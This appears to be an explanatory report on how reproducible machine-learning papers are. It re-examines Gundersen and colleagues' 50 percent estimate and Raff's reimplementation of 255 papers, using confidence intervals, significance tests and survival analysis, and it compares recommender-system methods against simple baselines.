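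The 51 percent is close to the headline figure only by coincidence. Li, Niu and Xiao's paper accounts for 34 of the 61 experiments that held up, and without it the rate is 27 of 73, or 37 percent. The paper by Peng and colleagues accounts for 24 of the 58 failures, and leaving out only that one gives 61 of 95, or 64 percent. Because removing a single paper changes the rate this much, the rate is weak evidence about a typical paper.

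One remedy is to average the share of completed experiments that held up in each paper, so that every paper has the same weight. For the 17 papers with results, the six Successes contribute 1 each, the Failures contribute 0, and the five Partial Successes contribute 0.74, 0.57, 0.50, 0.50 and 0.13. The total is about 8.4, for an average of 50 percent. If the five papers without a result count as zero, the average falls to 38 percent. This method separates Li, Niu and Xiao from Akay and Karaboga, but it still gives Saad and colleagues full marks for one experiment.

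Counting experiments also makes the evidence look stronger than it is. Treating all 119 results as independent gives a 95 percent interval of 42 to 60 percent around the 51 percent figure. That interval is too narrow, because experiments from the same paper usually share code, data preparation and the second team's misunderstandings, so they tend to succeed or fail together. All 24 experiments from Peng and colleagues failed. If each had an independent 50 percent chance of success, the probability of that would be about one in 17 million. A single setup mistake by either team is a much more likely explanation.

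Scoring by experiment creates a further difficulty, because a match on a rival method counts as much as a match on the paper's main result. A paper that compares its own method with nine rivals on four data sets has 40 experiments, and 36 of them are runs of somebody else's method. The team usually began with the first eligible experiment, which may not be the most important one.

Gundersen has since helped propose a way around this. *Automated Reproducibility Has a Problem Statement Problem* (Snelleman, Lawrence and colleagues, 2026) represents a study as a graph that links each hypothesis to the experiments that test it, and links those experiments to their outcomes, the analysis of the outcomes and the interpretation. One experiment can bear on several hypotheses. The measure of success is how much of the graph a second team can reproduce so that the hypotheses still stand. Such a graph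 for Akay and Karaboga's paper would show whether the one match supported the central finding or a side comparison.

Snelleman and colleagues have proposed this but have not yet used it to score reproductions. They tested whether a language model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, could extract the graphs from 20 papers, and asked an author of each paper to correct the output. In 15 of the 20, the model captured all the hypotheses and experiments at least to some degree. But the authors edited about two thirds of the hypotheses, mostly lightly, and about 70 percent of the experimental results were wrong or missing. Extraction is difficult partly because AI papers rarely state a hypothesis. They tend to give research questions and findings, so someone has to reconstruct what the experiments were supposed to show, and two people may do it differently.

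### The range around 11 of 22

Gundersen and colleagues call their estimate "highly uncertain", mainly because of the small sample, but they don't give an interval. For k successes among n papers, with p = k/n and z = 1.96 for 95 percent confidence, the two ends of the Wilson interval are

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n).

With p = 0.5 and n = 22, the Wilson interval is 0.5 ± 0.193, or about 31 to 69 percent. The simpler textbook formula, p ± z√(p(1 − p)/n), gives a similar range here (29 to 71 percent) but is unreliable when p is near zero. The team completed and fully reproduced one paper in 22, and for that rate the textbook formula gives a lower limit of minus 4 percent, which is impossible. The Wilson interval for the same rate is 1 to 22 percent. For the six full Successes, it is 13 to 48 percent.

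These intervals treat the 22 papers as random draws, although the team took them from the top of a ranking. They also don't account for the choice of scoring rule. Changing the rule lowers the rate from 50 to 27 percent on the same papers and results, so the gap isn't due to sampling luck, and a larger sample would not remove it.

The eight papers that the team never started add a separate uncertainty, which can be bounded without any assumption about chance. The rate for the 30 sampled papers would be 11/30, or 37 percent, if all eight had failed, and 19/30, or 63 percent, if all eight had counted as reproduced. The five papers with No Result are also unknown if the question is whether their findings are right. Including them raises the upper limit to 24/30, or 80 percent, and leaves the lower limit at 37 percent.

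Where the rate falls between these limits depends on what it is supposed to measure. The team set the eight papers aside because they could not get the data or the hardware, so they would almost certainly have got no results for most of them within 40 hours. If the rate measures what an outsider can reproduce in a week, it is therefore close to 37 percent for all 30 papers. If it measures how many papers have correct findings, anything from 37 to 80 percent is compatible with the team's results, even under a rule that accepts a single match, because a paper on closed data may still be sound.

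## Whether sharing code and data explains which papers reproduced

Of the 22 papers that Gundersen and colleagues tried to reproduce, seven came with code and data (R4) and 15 with data only (R3). The team at least partly reproduced six of the seven (86 percent), but only five of the 15 (33 percent). They treat this gap as their main finding and conclude that authors should share both code and data unless they can explain why they can't.

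| Available | Success | Partial Success | Failure | No Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code and data (7 papers) | 5 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Data only (15 papers) | 1 | 4 | 5 | 5 |

The one Failure in the first row is the paper by Peng and colleagues. All 22 papers had accessible data, so the comparison can show only what sharing code adds.

### How firm the gap is

The study gives no confidence intervals or significance test for the two rates. The 95 percent Wilson intervals, calculated for this report from the study's results table, are 49 to 97 percent for papers with code and 15 to 58 percent for papers without, so they overlap slightly.

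Fisher's exact test gives the probability of a split at least this uneven if code made no difference and the seven papers with code were a random seven of the 22. There are 170,544 ways to choose seven papers from 22. In 5,082 of them, exactly six of the seven are among the 11 reproduced papers (462 ways to choose the six, times 11 ways to choose one paper that wasn't reproduced). In another 330, all seven are. Together these are 3.2 percent of the choices. An equally uneven split in the other direction is just as likely, so the two-sided p-value is about 0.06, slightly above the usual threshold of 0.05.

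The result changes a good deal with small changes to the comparison:

| What the comparison counts | With code | Without code | Two-sided p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reproduced at least in part | 6/7 | 5/15 | 0.06 |
| Full Success only | 5/7 | 1/15 | 0.004 |
| At least in part, among papers that gave a result | 6/7 | 5/10 | 0.30 |
| At least in part, with DeCAF moved to the code group | 6/8 | 5/14 | 0.18 |

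The last row reflects doubt about whether DeCAF came without code. Moving that paper triples the p-value. The third row leaves out the five papers with No Result, none of which came with code. Much of the gap comes from these five, because the team got a result to compare for all seven papers with code but for only ten of the other 15.

The gap reverses when experiments are counted instead of papers. With code, 20 of 45 completed experiments reproduced (44 percent), compared with 41 of 74 without it (55 percent). But Peng and colleagues' paper accounts for most of the failures in the first group, and the bee-colony paper by Li, Niu and Xiao accounts for most of the successes in the second. Excluding those two papers, 20 of 21 experiments reproduced with code and 7 of 28 without it. The evidence leans towards a real difference, but 22 papers are too few to estimate its size.

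### Other reasons for the gap

Nobody randomly assigned the papers to share or withhold code. Authors who trust their results may be more willing to let others run their code, and authors who keep tidy code may also run more careful experiments. Some methods are also meant for other people to use, such as XGBoost, which is both a software package and a research result.

Snelleman and colleagues scored 918 more recent papers. Those without code rarely had other practical documentation of the method, such as detailed pseudo-code, in its place. Papers with public code also tended to document their settings better, but the correlation between public code and the effort needed to recover the settings was weak (−0.21). Sharing code is therefore partly a sign of better documentation in general, but a weak one.

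The 40-hour limit also favours papers with code, because a team that has to write a method from scratch may use up that time before it gets any result. Gundersen's team recorded an average of 25 hours for papers with code and 35 for the others, and completed half of the experiments from papers with code and 29 percent of the rest. The averages are rough because the team entered 40 hours for abandoned attempts. With a longer limit, some of the five papers with No Result might have been reproduced or classed as Failures.

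Even with unlimited time, papers with shared code would face an easier test, because rerunning the original program is easier than reaching the same conclusion with a new one. Their reproduction rate would be higher even if the papers in both groups were equally sound. The gap between 86 and 33 percent is therefore better evidence of how much code helps an outsider than of which papers are right.

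### Twenty kinds of problem

Gundersen and colleagues also recorded the problems they met in each attempt, 69 in total, and sorted them into 20 types. The most common type, found in 12 papers, was an ambiguous description of how the authors had implemented the method or experiment. For each type, the team calculated the share of affected papers they failed to reproduce. They then fitted a logistic regression, which adds up a weight for each problem a paper has and converts the total into a probability of being reproduced, so a negative weight lowers that probability.

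| Problem | Papers affected | Not reproduced | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data set online differs from the one in the paper | 5 | 5 | −1.00 |
| Split into training and test data not described | 4 | 4 | −0.82 |
| Ambiguous description of the implementation | 12 | 7 | −0.15 |
| Code for the method shared, but not for the experiments | 5 | 1 | 0.16 |
| Settings not shared | 6 | 2 | 0.39 |
| Random seed or number generator not specified | 4 | 0 | 0.88 |

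The team concludes from this that documenting data matters a great deal, while poor or incomplete code does little harm as long as authors share some. The model correctly classified 20 of the 22 papers (91 percent).

That accuracy means very little, because the team scored the model on the same papers used to fit it. They held out no test set because the sample was so small and they wanted the weights rather than predictions. There are 4,194,304 ways to label 22 papers as reproduced or not. If the papers' problems formed no special pattern, a model with 20 weights and a constant could match all but two of those labellings perfectly, so it would almost certainly fit labels assigned by coin toss. It could match fewer labellings of the real data, because most papers had only a few of the problems, but a good fit was still likely whether or not the problems affected reproduction.

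The model's weight for random seeds links unspecified seeds with successful reproduction, probably because the team noticed missing seeds when it had code to read, and it reproduced nearly all the papers with code. Reading the weight as evidence that leaving out the seed helps others would be misleading. The same applies to incomplete code, unclear versions and poor comments, which can only be found where authors have shared something. Peng and colleagues' paper was the only R4 paper that the team didn't reproduce, so the study can't show whether better code documentation would have helped.

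The finding about data has more behind it. If the data online differ from the data in the paper, a second team is running a different experiment, so a mismatch could easily change the result. The team reproduced none of the five papers with this problem. The probability of that by chance is 1.8 percent, or 3.5 percent two-sided. However, this is the most striking of 20 types, and the standard correction multiplies the p-value by 20, which leaves no evidence at all. (The correction is too harsh here, because most types were too rare to give a low p-value.)

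The scores that Snelleman and colleagues gave the same 22 papers suggest nearly the opposite. Scores for code and settings correlated with success, but scores for data documentation had almost no correlation with it (0.07). Neither analysis settles the question. The code score depends heavily on whether authors released code, so it partly repeats the comparison of 86 with 33 percent. The data scores varied little because all the papers used public data.

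### Lower rates from studies of shared code

Other researchers have reported rates well below 86 percent for shared code. Gundersen and colleagues say that three studies repeated 25, 26 and 32 percent of papers by executing the open experiments, but only the 25 percent rate fits that description. It comes from Arvan, Pina and Parde (2022), whose *Reproducibility in Computational Linguistics* tested papers on language processing. The 26 percent rate comes from Stodden, Seiler and Ma (2018), who looked at computational papers in the journal *Science*. The 32 percent rate comes from Collberg and Proebsting (2016), whose *Repeatability in Computer Systems Research* looked at papers on computer systems.

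| Study | Papers in the denominator | What counted as success | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arvan and colleagues | 8 random papers with a link to code | The code gave any results | 25% |
| Stodden and colleagues | 204 papers, with or without materials | Results reproduced, estimated from 22 attempts | 26% |
| Collberg and Proebsting | 402 papers whose results relied on code, released or not | Code obtained and built within 30 minutes | 32% |

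Collberg and Proebsting tested only whether code could be built into a program that starts, and did not check any published results. They also counted a paper as lacking code if its authors sent only part of it, took more than two months or asked for a signed licence. Collberg, Proebsting and Warren (2015), in *Repeatability and Benefaction in Computer Systems Research*, report that the build rate rose to 48 percent when their assistants had unlimited time. The result of a build test also depends on who runs it. Brown University's *Examining "Reproducibility in Computer Science"*, a public re-check of the group's builds, lists 34 systems that the group had marked as not building but other people built, and none that the group had marked as building but others could not build.

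Stodden's 26 percent is low mainly because her team often couldn't get the materials. They obtained them for 44 percent of the 204 papers, according to *A large-scale study on research code quality and execution*. Only 24 papers provided code and data themselves, and *Replicability or reproducibility?* reports that about a quarter of the other authors never replied, while many of the rest gave evasive answers or made promises they didn't keep. According to Snelleman and colleagues, Stodden's team judged 56 papers likely to be reproducible, tried 22 of these at random, and reproduced 21. If the same share of all 56 would reproduce, the total would be about 53 papers, or 26 percent of the 204. That is also about 60 percent of the papers with materials, which is the better figure to compare with the 86 percent.

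Arvan and colleagues come closest to a direct comparison. They drew their eight papers at random from 723 papers with links to code at a 2021 conference, tried to run the code, and asked the authors for help when they got stuck. One program crashed after an hour. Another needed a file that was no longer online, and a third relied on an abandoned scoring package. Two releases did not make clear what to run. For the sixth paper, the authors supplied a fix too late for the team to test.

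The two successes might not count as reproduced under stricter rules. For one paper, the team got 87.7 percent accuracy against a published 90.5, but it trained the model for one pass through the data instead of 200. For the other, one version of the model scored 5.8 against a published 33.2. A second version scored 34.8, below the published 41.3, but still clearly beat its rivals, so Gundersen's team might have called this paper a Partial Success.

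Part of the difference between 25 and 86 percent arises because Gundersen's team wrote missing code itself, whereas Arvan and colleagues considered reimplementation outside the scope of their study. The papers also differ, and code for a highly cited paper has probably had more users to find its faults than code for a randomly chosen one. Chance may also explain much of the difference, since the 95 percent confidence interval for two of eight is 7 to 59 percent. Arvan and colleagues cite an earlier study in their field by Wieling and colleagues, who used the original code and data and came close to the published results for six of ten papers.

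### Whether released code can hide gaps in a paper

Raff and Farris (2022) argue in *A Siren Song of Open Source Reproducibility* that releasing code can do harm. In their view, a result that others can get only by running the authors' program is at best ineffective science, because nobody knows what makes the method work. Without released code, people who want to use a method have to build it from the paper. Methods that work then spread, and failures put pressure on the authors to correct their description. Released code removes that pressure. It also creates what Raff and Farris call a moral hazard, since authors can leave awkward details to the code and reviewers can run it without checking that it matches the paper.

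Raff and Farris's main example is word2vec, a widely used 2013 program that represents words as lists of numbers. Researchers studied it for years through the released code or direct translations of it. They say six years passed before anyone publicly documented that the paper and the code perform different steps. They suspect that the same reliance on existing code explains the trouble with paragraph vectors, the follow-up method by Le and Mikolov. Their second example is Adam, a standard method for adjusting a network's weights during training. Many people have rebuilt it successfully, but neither the paper nor the code explains how its authors chose the default settings, which are not ideal for every task.

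In the 50 percent study, two papers counted as reproduced even though the team found that their experimental setup was either not described or different from the article.

People can compare released code with the paper, though Raff and Farris argue that few readers will catch a discrepancy because code is harder to understand than good prose. That may be true of most readers, but a researcher whose own version fails to match has good reason to look, as *Re-run, Repeat, Reproduce, Reuse, Replicate* (2017) points out. The word2vec mismatch was found because the code was available to compare with the paper. *Do Papers Tell the Whole Story?* (2026) makes the same point about bioinformatics, where growing access to code has exposed inconsistencies that nobody could have seen before.

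Raff and Farris admit they have no good evidence for what would have happened without the code, and don't know how to design an experiment to get it. Authors who withhold code should feel the greatest need to explain their method, but Snelleman and colleagues found that they seldom document it any better, which counts somewhat against Raff and Farris. They could answer that the pressure comes later, when other people try to use the method. But for the five papers with No Result, withholding code left Gundersen's team with nothing to compare. Raff and Farris's stronger point is that a successful rerun can't show whether the paper describes the method correctly.

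### What stops users of released code now

Releasing code has become much more common since the papers in the 50 percent study were published. Snelleman and colleagues estimate that 71 percent of empirical papers at seven leading conferences and journals from 2022 to 2024 published their implementation, although about 7 percent of the links were broken or led to nothing.

Released code is often incomplete. *Position: More Rigorous Software Engineering Would Improve Reproducibility in Machine Learning Research* (Wolter and Veeramacheneni, 2025) examined 1,008 code repositories linked from papers at ICML 2024, a leading machine-learning conference. Of these, 95 percent had a readme file, but only 39 percent had one of the two standard files that list the software a program needs. Some authors put that list elsewhere, so the share of repositories that include one is somewhat higher. Without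 the list, a user has to guess which libraries and versions to install.

Li, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *ReproRepo*, collected complaints from people who had tried to use such code. Most researchers publish their programs on GitHub, where anyone can post a public problem report called an issue. Li and colleagues used a language model to find 7,553 issues about reproducing a paper's results, covering 1,149 papers from the NeurIPS 2022, NeurIPS 2024 and ICLR 2026 conferences. They sorted the issues by whether the program crashed at the start, crashed later, or ran without an error but with the wrong setup or the wrong numbers.

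A wrong setup was the most common problem at every conference, accounting for 52 to 59 percent of the issues. The category covers releases that don't match what the paper describes, for example by containing a different trained model, preparing the data differently or lacking the evaluation that produced the published table. Individual scripts may still run without an error, so many of these releases would pass a test that requires only that code builds, as in Collberg and Proebsting's study, or gives some result, as in Arvan's.

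The collection can't provide a failure rate because Li and colleagues kept only papers with at least one relevant issue, which were 9 percent of the papers accepted at those conferences. The other 91 percent include papers without code, papers whose code nobody tried, and any that worked. When Li and colleagues had a coding agent read three repositories with no reported issues, it listed 18 possible problems, and a manual check supported 14.

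Another test measured whether agents could find the reported problems by reading the paper and the code, without running anything. For the ICLR papers, the best agent exactly identified at least one reported problem in 60 percent of cases, and in 51 percent when it had only the code. Late crashes and wrong numbers were harder to find by reading than wrong setups.

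## One researcher's attempt to reimplement 255 papers

Before the 50 percent study appeared, the main estimate of machine learning's reproduction rate came from one person. Between 2012 and 2017, Edward Raff began reimplementing 255 papers, each proposing at least one new method. In 2019 he reported reproducing 162 of them, or 63.5 percent. He wrote the code himself, apart from standard libraries, and did not look at the original code. Raff argues that a scientifically complete paper should be reproducible this way.

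### How the papers entered the sample

Raff maintains JSAT, a Java library of machine-learning methods, and made most of his attempts in order to expand it, not to measure a reproduction rate. He had earlier spent four years on an arithmetic library, where every bug forced him to work out the original papers again, so he took notes on JSAT from the beginning. Those notes later became the study's data.

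The sample therefore reflects his interests and the needs of the library. It includes 36 papers on kernel methods, an older family of techniques for classifying data, and 28 on deep learning. The oldest paper is from 1984, and most are from 2000 or later. A sizeable minority describe well-known algorithms that others had already reimplemented and explained in lecture notes.

A paper's chance of selection depended on whether Raff wanted the method, and perhaps on whether he thought he could build it. In a random draw, every paper in the target population would have a known chance of selection. A reviewer for the NeurIPS conference, which published the study, called the biased sample the study's main weakness.

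Raff also dropped papers if he knew the authors well or had seen their code before he succeeded. The second rule kept the attempts independent, but it may have raised the reproduction rate, because someone who is stuck has more reason to open the authors' code than someone whose program already works. If Raff opened the code when he was stuck, he dropped the paper instead of counting it as a failure. He doesn't say how many papers he dropped. If there were 40 and all would otherwise have failed, counting them would have lowered the rate to 162 of 295, or 55 percent.

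### What counted as reproduced

Raff counted a paper as reproduced if his own code confirmed "the majority (75%+)" of its claims. Gundersen and colleagues correctly describe this rule once as 75 percent of the claims, but they also misstate it once as more than 75 percent of the experiments.

Raff had further rules for deciding whether a claim held:

- For improvements measured in orders of magnitude, the same order of magnitude was enough. If a paper reported a 700-fold speed-up, 300-fold would pass.
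- For comparisons with other methods, at least 90 percent of the new method's rankings had to match. If the paper's method was the most accurate on 95 percent of tasks, Raff's version had to win on 90 percent of that share, or 85.5 percent of the tasks. (His paper prints 81 percent, apparently an arithmetic slip.)
- As a last resort, he accepted numbers within 10 percent of the published ones, or better.
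- For results without a numerical score, such as the quality of generated images, he made a subjective comparison.

The 10 percent rule is loose for comparing methods. A classifier with a published accuracy of 92 percent could score 83 percent and pass, even if its closest rival scored 90. Raff doesn't report how many papers passed this way. A second NeurIPS reviewer found the definition of reproducibility vague and asked whether it meant coming close to the published scores or beating the competitors. The published rules cover both, so Raff may have spelled them out in response, after the attempts were over.

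It is also unclear what data he used. He reproduced 24 of the 41 papers that used no public data sets. He may have tested some of these on other data, which would be replication in the sense used here.

### Which features went with success

Raff recorded 26 features of each paper and tested each feature separately. Ten had a statistically significant relationship with success. The rates below come from the counts in his appendix.

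| Feature | Papers reproduced |
|---|---|
| Readings needed to implement the method | One: 45/45 (100%); two or three: 70/78 (90%); four or five: 33/57 (58%); six or more: 14/75 (19%) |
| Emphasis | Empirical: 66/80 (83%); balanced: 65/91 (71%); theoretical: 31/84 (37%) |
| Settings (hyperparameters) | Specified: 138/192 (72%); partly: 3/8 (38%); not specified: 21/55 (38%) |
| Pseudo-code | None: 58/79 (73%); terse list of steps: 23/57 (40%); standard: 67/102 (66%); close to real code: 14/17 (82%) |
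| Size of the program | Up to 500 lines: 82/103 (80%); 500 to 1,500: 50/88 (57%); more: 30/64 (47%) |
| Hardware needed | Desktop: 135/213 (63%); consumer GPU: 24/29 (83%); server: 3/3; cluster: 0/10 |

Readability had the strongest relationship with successful reproduction, but Raff measured it by how many times he had to read a paper before he felt he had implemented the whole method. He would reread a paper more often if he was struggling to implement it, so the measure partly reflects how the attempt went. Program size has a similar weakness, because Raff estimated it from experience when an attempt failed and no code was available.

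The result for settings is less subjective and unsurprising. The pattern for pseudo-code, an outline of a program that mixes code and ordinary language, is less obvious. Papers without any were reproduced more often than papers with a terse list of steps. Raff suggests that readers of such lists have to jump between parts of the paper, while a paper without pseudo-code may explain the method well in prose.

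Raff's success rate also varied by subject. He reproduced 27 of the 28 deep-learning papers but none of the six on Bayesian methods or the four on fairness. He says he is not an expert in every subject and warns against drawing conclusions about whole fields from these figures.

Raff succeeded more often with papers that had more tables per page and less often with papers that had more equations, but the evidence for both patterns is weaker. With 26 tests, chance would produce about one significant result at the 5 percent level. The results for equations (p = 0.004) and tables (p = 0.010) would not remain significant after the standard correction for that many tests, although most of the other significant results easily would. Many of the features also overlap. For example, papers Raff needed to read only once had fewer equations per page than the rest.

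Raff found no significant relationship between whether he could reproduce a paper and its year of publication, type of venue or use of a simplified example problem. Code release also made little difference. He reproduced 68 percent of papers with released code and 59 percent of those without, a gap that could be due to chance. Raff never used the code, so his comparison tests whether authors who release code also write papers that are easier to reproduce. His result is compatible with the gap of 86 to 33 percent in the 50 percent study, and suggests that the larger gap came mostly from having the code to run. Raff's 9-point gap may even be too large, because he excluded papers whose code he had seen, which could only remove papers with available code.

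He did not record why attempts failed, but from memory he lists unclear notation, missing steps, equations whose derivatives readers had to work out themselves, and missing settings. He rarely suspected that a paper's results were false.

### What happened when he wrote to the authors

Raff emailed questions about 50 papers to their authors. He received replies about 26 papers and reproduced 22 of them (85 percent). He received no reply about the other 24 and reproduced only one (4 percent).

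Gundersen and colleagues misread Raff when they write that he "saw an increase from 63.5% reproducibility to 84%" after contacting authors. The 63.5 percent is the final rate for all 255 papers, including those he asked about. The 84 percent, which should round to 85, is the rate for only the 26 papers whose authors replied. Raff did not report separate rates for before and after contact. Hicsonmez, Samet and Marlet (2026) make a similar mistake in *Position: Let's Strengthen Verifiability If We Can't Enforce Reproducibility*, writing that reproducibility "increases to 85%" when the authors help.

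The papers he asked about actually did worse than the rest:

| Papers | Reproduced | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Authors replied | 22/26 | 85% |
| No author replied | 1/24 | 4% |
| All contacted | 23/50 | 46% |
| Not contacted | 139/205 | 68% |
| All papers | 162/255 | 63.5% |

Raff presumably wrote to authors when he was stuck, so the 50 papers were probably harder than average, and the result doesn't show that writing to authors does harm. The contrast between 85 and 4 percent suggests that replies helped, but authors who answer questions may also write clearer papers. Raff adds that a reply may have encouraged him to keep trying.

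Without replies from authors, Raff would have reproduced between 55 and 63.5 percent of the 255 papers, assuming each reply helped only with the paper it concerned. The lower figure counts all 22 of his successes after a reply as failures, which leaves 140 papers reproduced. His data therefore give no support for expecting contact with authors to raise the rate by 20 points.

### Failure as unfinished work

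One of Raff's successful attempts took four and a half years, with interruptions. If he had stopped after four years, the paper would have counted as a failure. A third NeurIPS reviewer asked how long the attempts had taken, and Raff took up the question in *Research Reproducibility as a Survival Analysis* (2020).

Survival analysis comes from medicine, where researchers study how long patients live. If a patient is still alive when the study ends, researchers know only that the patient survived longer than the time observed, and they call the observation censored. In Raff's version, the event is a successful reproduction instead of a death. A failed attempt is censored because it shows only that the paper needs more effort than the tester spent.

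In this invented example, a tester attempts four papers, A to D, first with a limit of 40 hours per paper and then with a limit of 100.

| Paper | Hours needed | With a 40-hour limit | With a 100-hour limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | Reproduced | Reproduced |
| B | 30 | Reproduced | Reproduced |
| C | 90 | Needs more than 40 | Reproduced |
| D | Impossible | Needs more than 40 | Needs more than 100 |
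| Rate | | 50% | 75% |

The two columns differ only in the limit, not in the papers. After 40 hours, the tester can't tell paper C, which needs more work, from paper D, which nobody can reproduce.

Raff could work out how long 90 of his 162 successful attempts took, using start dates from his paper-cataloguing software and completion dates from the public history of JSAT. The average was 218.8 days and the median was 53.5, because a few very long attempts raised the average. These are calendar days, so they include time he spent on other things.

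They still give a rough idea of how much a deadline would have mattered. About half of the dated successes took longer than 53.5 days. If the undated ones were similar and Raff had stopped every attempt at that point, he would have reproduced about 81 of the 255 papers, or 32 percent. He might have worked faster with a deadline, so the figure would probably have been higher.

To relate the features to time, Raff used a Cox model, a standard tool in survival analysis:

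λ(t | x) = λ₀(t) · exp(β·x).

Here λ is the rate at which papers not yet reproduced by time t are then reproduced, and λ₀ is a baseline rate that can change over time. The list x contains the paper's features, and β contains their weights. Each feature multiplies the baseline by a fixed factor, which was 4.46 for excellent readability and 0.27 for low readability. A factor of 4.46 means that the rate of success at any given moment is 4.46 times as high. Raff reads it as a 4.46-fold reduction in the time needed, but the average time falls by that much only if the baseline rate is constant.

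The simpler Cox model showed no effect of publication year, but a more flexible version suggested that papers published since 2005 have taken increasingly long to reproduce. In the 2019 study, publication year was unrelated to eventual success.

The main difficulty is that Raff did not know how long he had worked on the 93 failures. He assumed he had probably spent more time on them than on the successes and entered the average of 218.8 days for each. The results were broadly the same when he entered the median instead. He also left out the 72 successes without dates, so his data contained 90 successes and 93 failures. The analysis can suggest which features speed up reproduction, but it can't provide a better estimate of the reproduction rate than 63.5 percent.

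The usual methods also require that the decision to stop work on a paper has nothing to do with its chance of success. *Survival Analysis Part I*, a medical tutorial, gives the example of patients who leave a trial because their condition is getting worse. If researchers treat them like everyone else, the results are too favourable. In the invented reproduction example, suppose the tester has a 40-hour limit but gives up on C after 20 hours because it looks hopeless. The standard method then treats C as if it had the same chance of success as B and D, the two papers still open. One of those two succeeds by 40 hours, so the method gives a rate of 1 − ¾ × ½, or 62.5 percent, when the correct rate at 40 hours is 50 percent.

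AI agents stop early too. In *RECLAIM*, Salunkhe, Ding and colleagues (2026) gave four agents a fixed amount of GPU time to reproduce one main result from each of 100 recent papers. The agents were not the strongest available. When the authors had released no code, the best agent reproduced 15 percent of the results. Across all the papers, failed attempts used, on average, only 29 percent of the time allowed. Most of the failures therefore happened because the agents chose to stop, and a higher limit alone might not have changed them.

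Ordinary survival models also assume that every case would eventually reach the event if someone waited long enough. Some papers may be impossible to reproduce, for example because a bug produced the published result. Statisticians have models that allow for a share p of cases that never reach the event. The proportion still open at time t is then

S(t) = p + (1 − p)S₀(t),

where S₀ describes the cases that can succeed. *survextrap*, a paper on statistical software, points out that the data can't show which group a censored case belongs to. The formula also fits a world in which every case could succeed but the chance shrinks towards zero. Raff's 93 failures could be papers that nobody can reproduce, papers that needed more time, or papers that needed someone with different expertise.

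### Why 63.5 and 50 percent don't compare two kinds of paper

It would be tempting to conclude that papers like those in Raff's sample are more reproducible than highly cited AI papers. Chance alone could account for the gap. The 95 percent Wilson interval for 162 of 255 is 57 to 69 percent, which lies almost entirely inside the interval of 31 to 69 percent for 11 of 22. The studies also differ in nearly everything else that affects a rate:

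| | Raff | Gundersen and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Selection | Own interests and library | Most cited each year |
| Testers | One person, often in familiar areas | A small team in many unfamiliar areas |
| Authors' code | Never used | Used for seven of 22 papers |
| Time | No fixed limit | 40 hours per paper |
| Questions to authors | For 50 papers | None |
| To count as reproduced | 75 percent of claims | One completed experiment |

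Raff's stricter scoring rule and lack of code should lower his rate, but he had more time and sometimes got help from authors, which should raise it. Gundersen's team attempted 15 papers without the authors' code, which makes those papers a closer match to Raff's. They reproduced five of them (33 percent) under their lenient rule. If at least 75 percent of a paper's completed experiments had to hold, only one of the 15 would pass (7 percent). Matching the code and, roughly, the scoring rule widens the gap between the two rates from 13.5 points to more than 50. Matching the time would narrow it again, perhaps by a lot, but nobody can convert Raff's calendar days into working hours.

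Raff's rate also depended on the mix of papers. It was 37 percent for the 84 theoretical papers and 77 percent for the rest, so someone with the same skills but different interests could have reported either figure.

Gundersen and colleagues think 63.5 percent is probably too high for machine learning as a whole, because Raff worked in a fairly narrow area and could apply what he learned from one method to the next. His success rate was not significantly related to the year he first attempted a paper, which is slight evidence against the second reason, though he may have taken on harder papers as he improved.

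Raff takes the opposite view in *Quantifying Independently Reproducible Machine Learning*, a 2020 article for the online magazine The Gradient. He calls his rate, given there as 62 percent, a lower bound because specialists might succeed where he failed. That is reasonable for the 255 papers he tried, provided his successes were real. But the rate for the whole field could be lower if the papers he didn't choose are harder to reproduce. Gundersen's objection is about the whole field, so both could be right.

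To find out whether the two kinds of paper really differ, the same testers would have to attempt both with the same materials, time limit and scoring rule.

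## Recommender systems whose results reproduced but lost to simple methods

Raff and Gundersen's team checked whether each new method beat the rival methods chosen in its own paper, even if those were weak. In *Are We Really Making Much Progress?*, Ferrari Dacrema, Cremonesi and Jannach (2019) looked for weak rivals in research on recommender systems, which suggest films, products or articles. They checked how many recent papers an outsider could rerun, and whether the methods in those papers beat carefully tuned versions of older, simpler ones.

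### Eighteen papers and seven reruns

The team searched four leading conference series from 2015 to 2018 and found 18 full-length papers that used deep learning to produce a ranked list of suggestions for each user. They called a paper reproducible "with reasonable effort" if they could get code that worked with at most minimal changes, and at least one of the original data sets with enough information to recreate the split into training and test data. If the materials weren't online, they wrote to the authors and waited 30 days. Seven of the 18 papers (39 percent) met both conditions.

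This mainly tests whether usable code and data are available. A paper failed if it came with only a skeleton of the code or used a company's private data, however good its results were. *A Troubling Analysis of Reproducibility and Progress in Recommender Systems Research* (Ferrari Dacrema, Boglio and colleagues, 2021), a larger version of the study, states that a paper could also pass without its reported numbers being matched. The 39 percent figure is therefore more comparable to the rates for obtaining and building code than to the 50 percent figure.

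The team reran the seven papers' experiments and added several simple methods, one of which just recommends the most popular items to everyone. Six of the seven new methods failed to beat the simple ones consistently. This verdict also depends on the scoring rule, because four of the seven beat every simple method on at least one data set and list length, but only Mult-VAE did so throughout. Even Mult-VAE was roughly level with SLIM, a linear method from 2011, on one measure for Netflix film ratings. The original Mult-VAE paper had already compared the method with SLIM, a strong rival, and claimed a lead of only about 3 percent.

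### A neural network against its nearest neighbours

One of the six was the Collaborative Memory Network (CMN), a neural network that learns which similar users to take into account when scoring an item. Ebesu, Shen and Fang (2018), in *Collaborative Memory Network for Recommendation Systems*, tested it on three data sets. One came from CiteULike, a website where people saved academic articles, and had 5,551 users and 16,980 articles. For each user, they hid one saved article among 100 that the user had not saved. A method scored a hit if it ranked the hidden article in its top five.

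An item-based nearest-neighbour method recommends articles similar to those a user has already saved. It treats two articles as similar if the same people saved both. For articles i and j, the similarity is

s = (rᵢ · rⱼ) / (‖rᵢ‖ ‖rⱼ‖ + h),

where rᵢ is a list with a 1 for each user who saved article i and a 0 for everyone else. The top line counts the users who saved both articles. Each ‖r‖ is the square root of the number who saved that article. To score a new article for a user, the method adds up its similarities to the articles the user has saved, counting only the k closest neighbours.

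The shrink term h keeps pairs of articles from getting a high similarity score when very few people saved them. Suppose 100 people saved article A, 100 saved B, and 60 saved both. With h = 0, the similarity of A and B is 60/100, or 0.6. If a single person saved both C and D and nobody else saved either, their similarity is 1, so they score higher than A and B despite almost no evidence. With h = 10, the similarity falls to 0.55 for A and B and to 0.09 for C and D.

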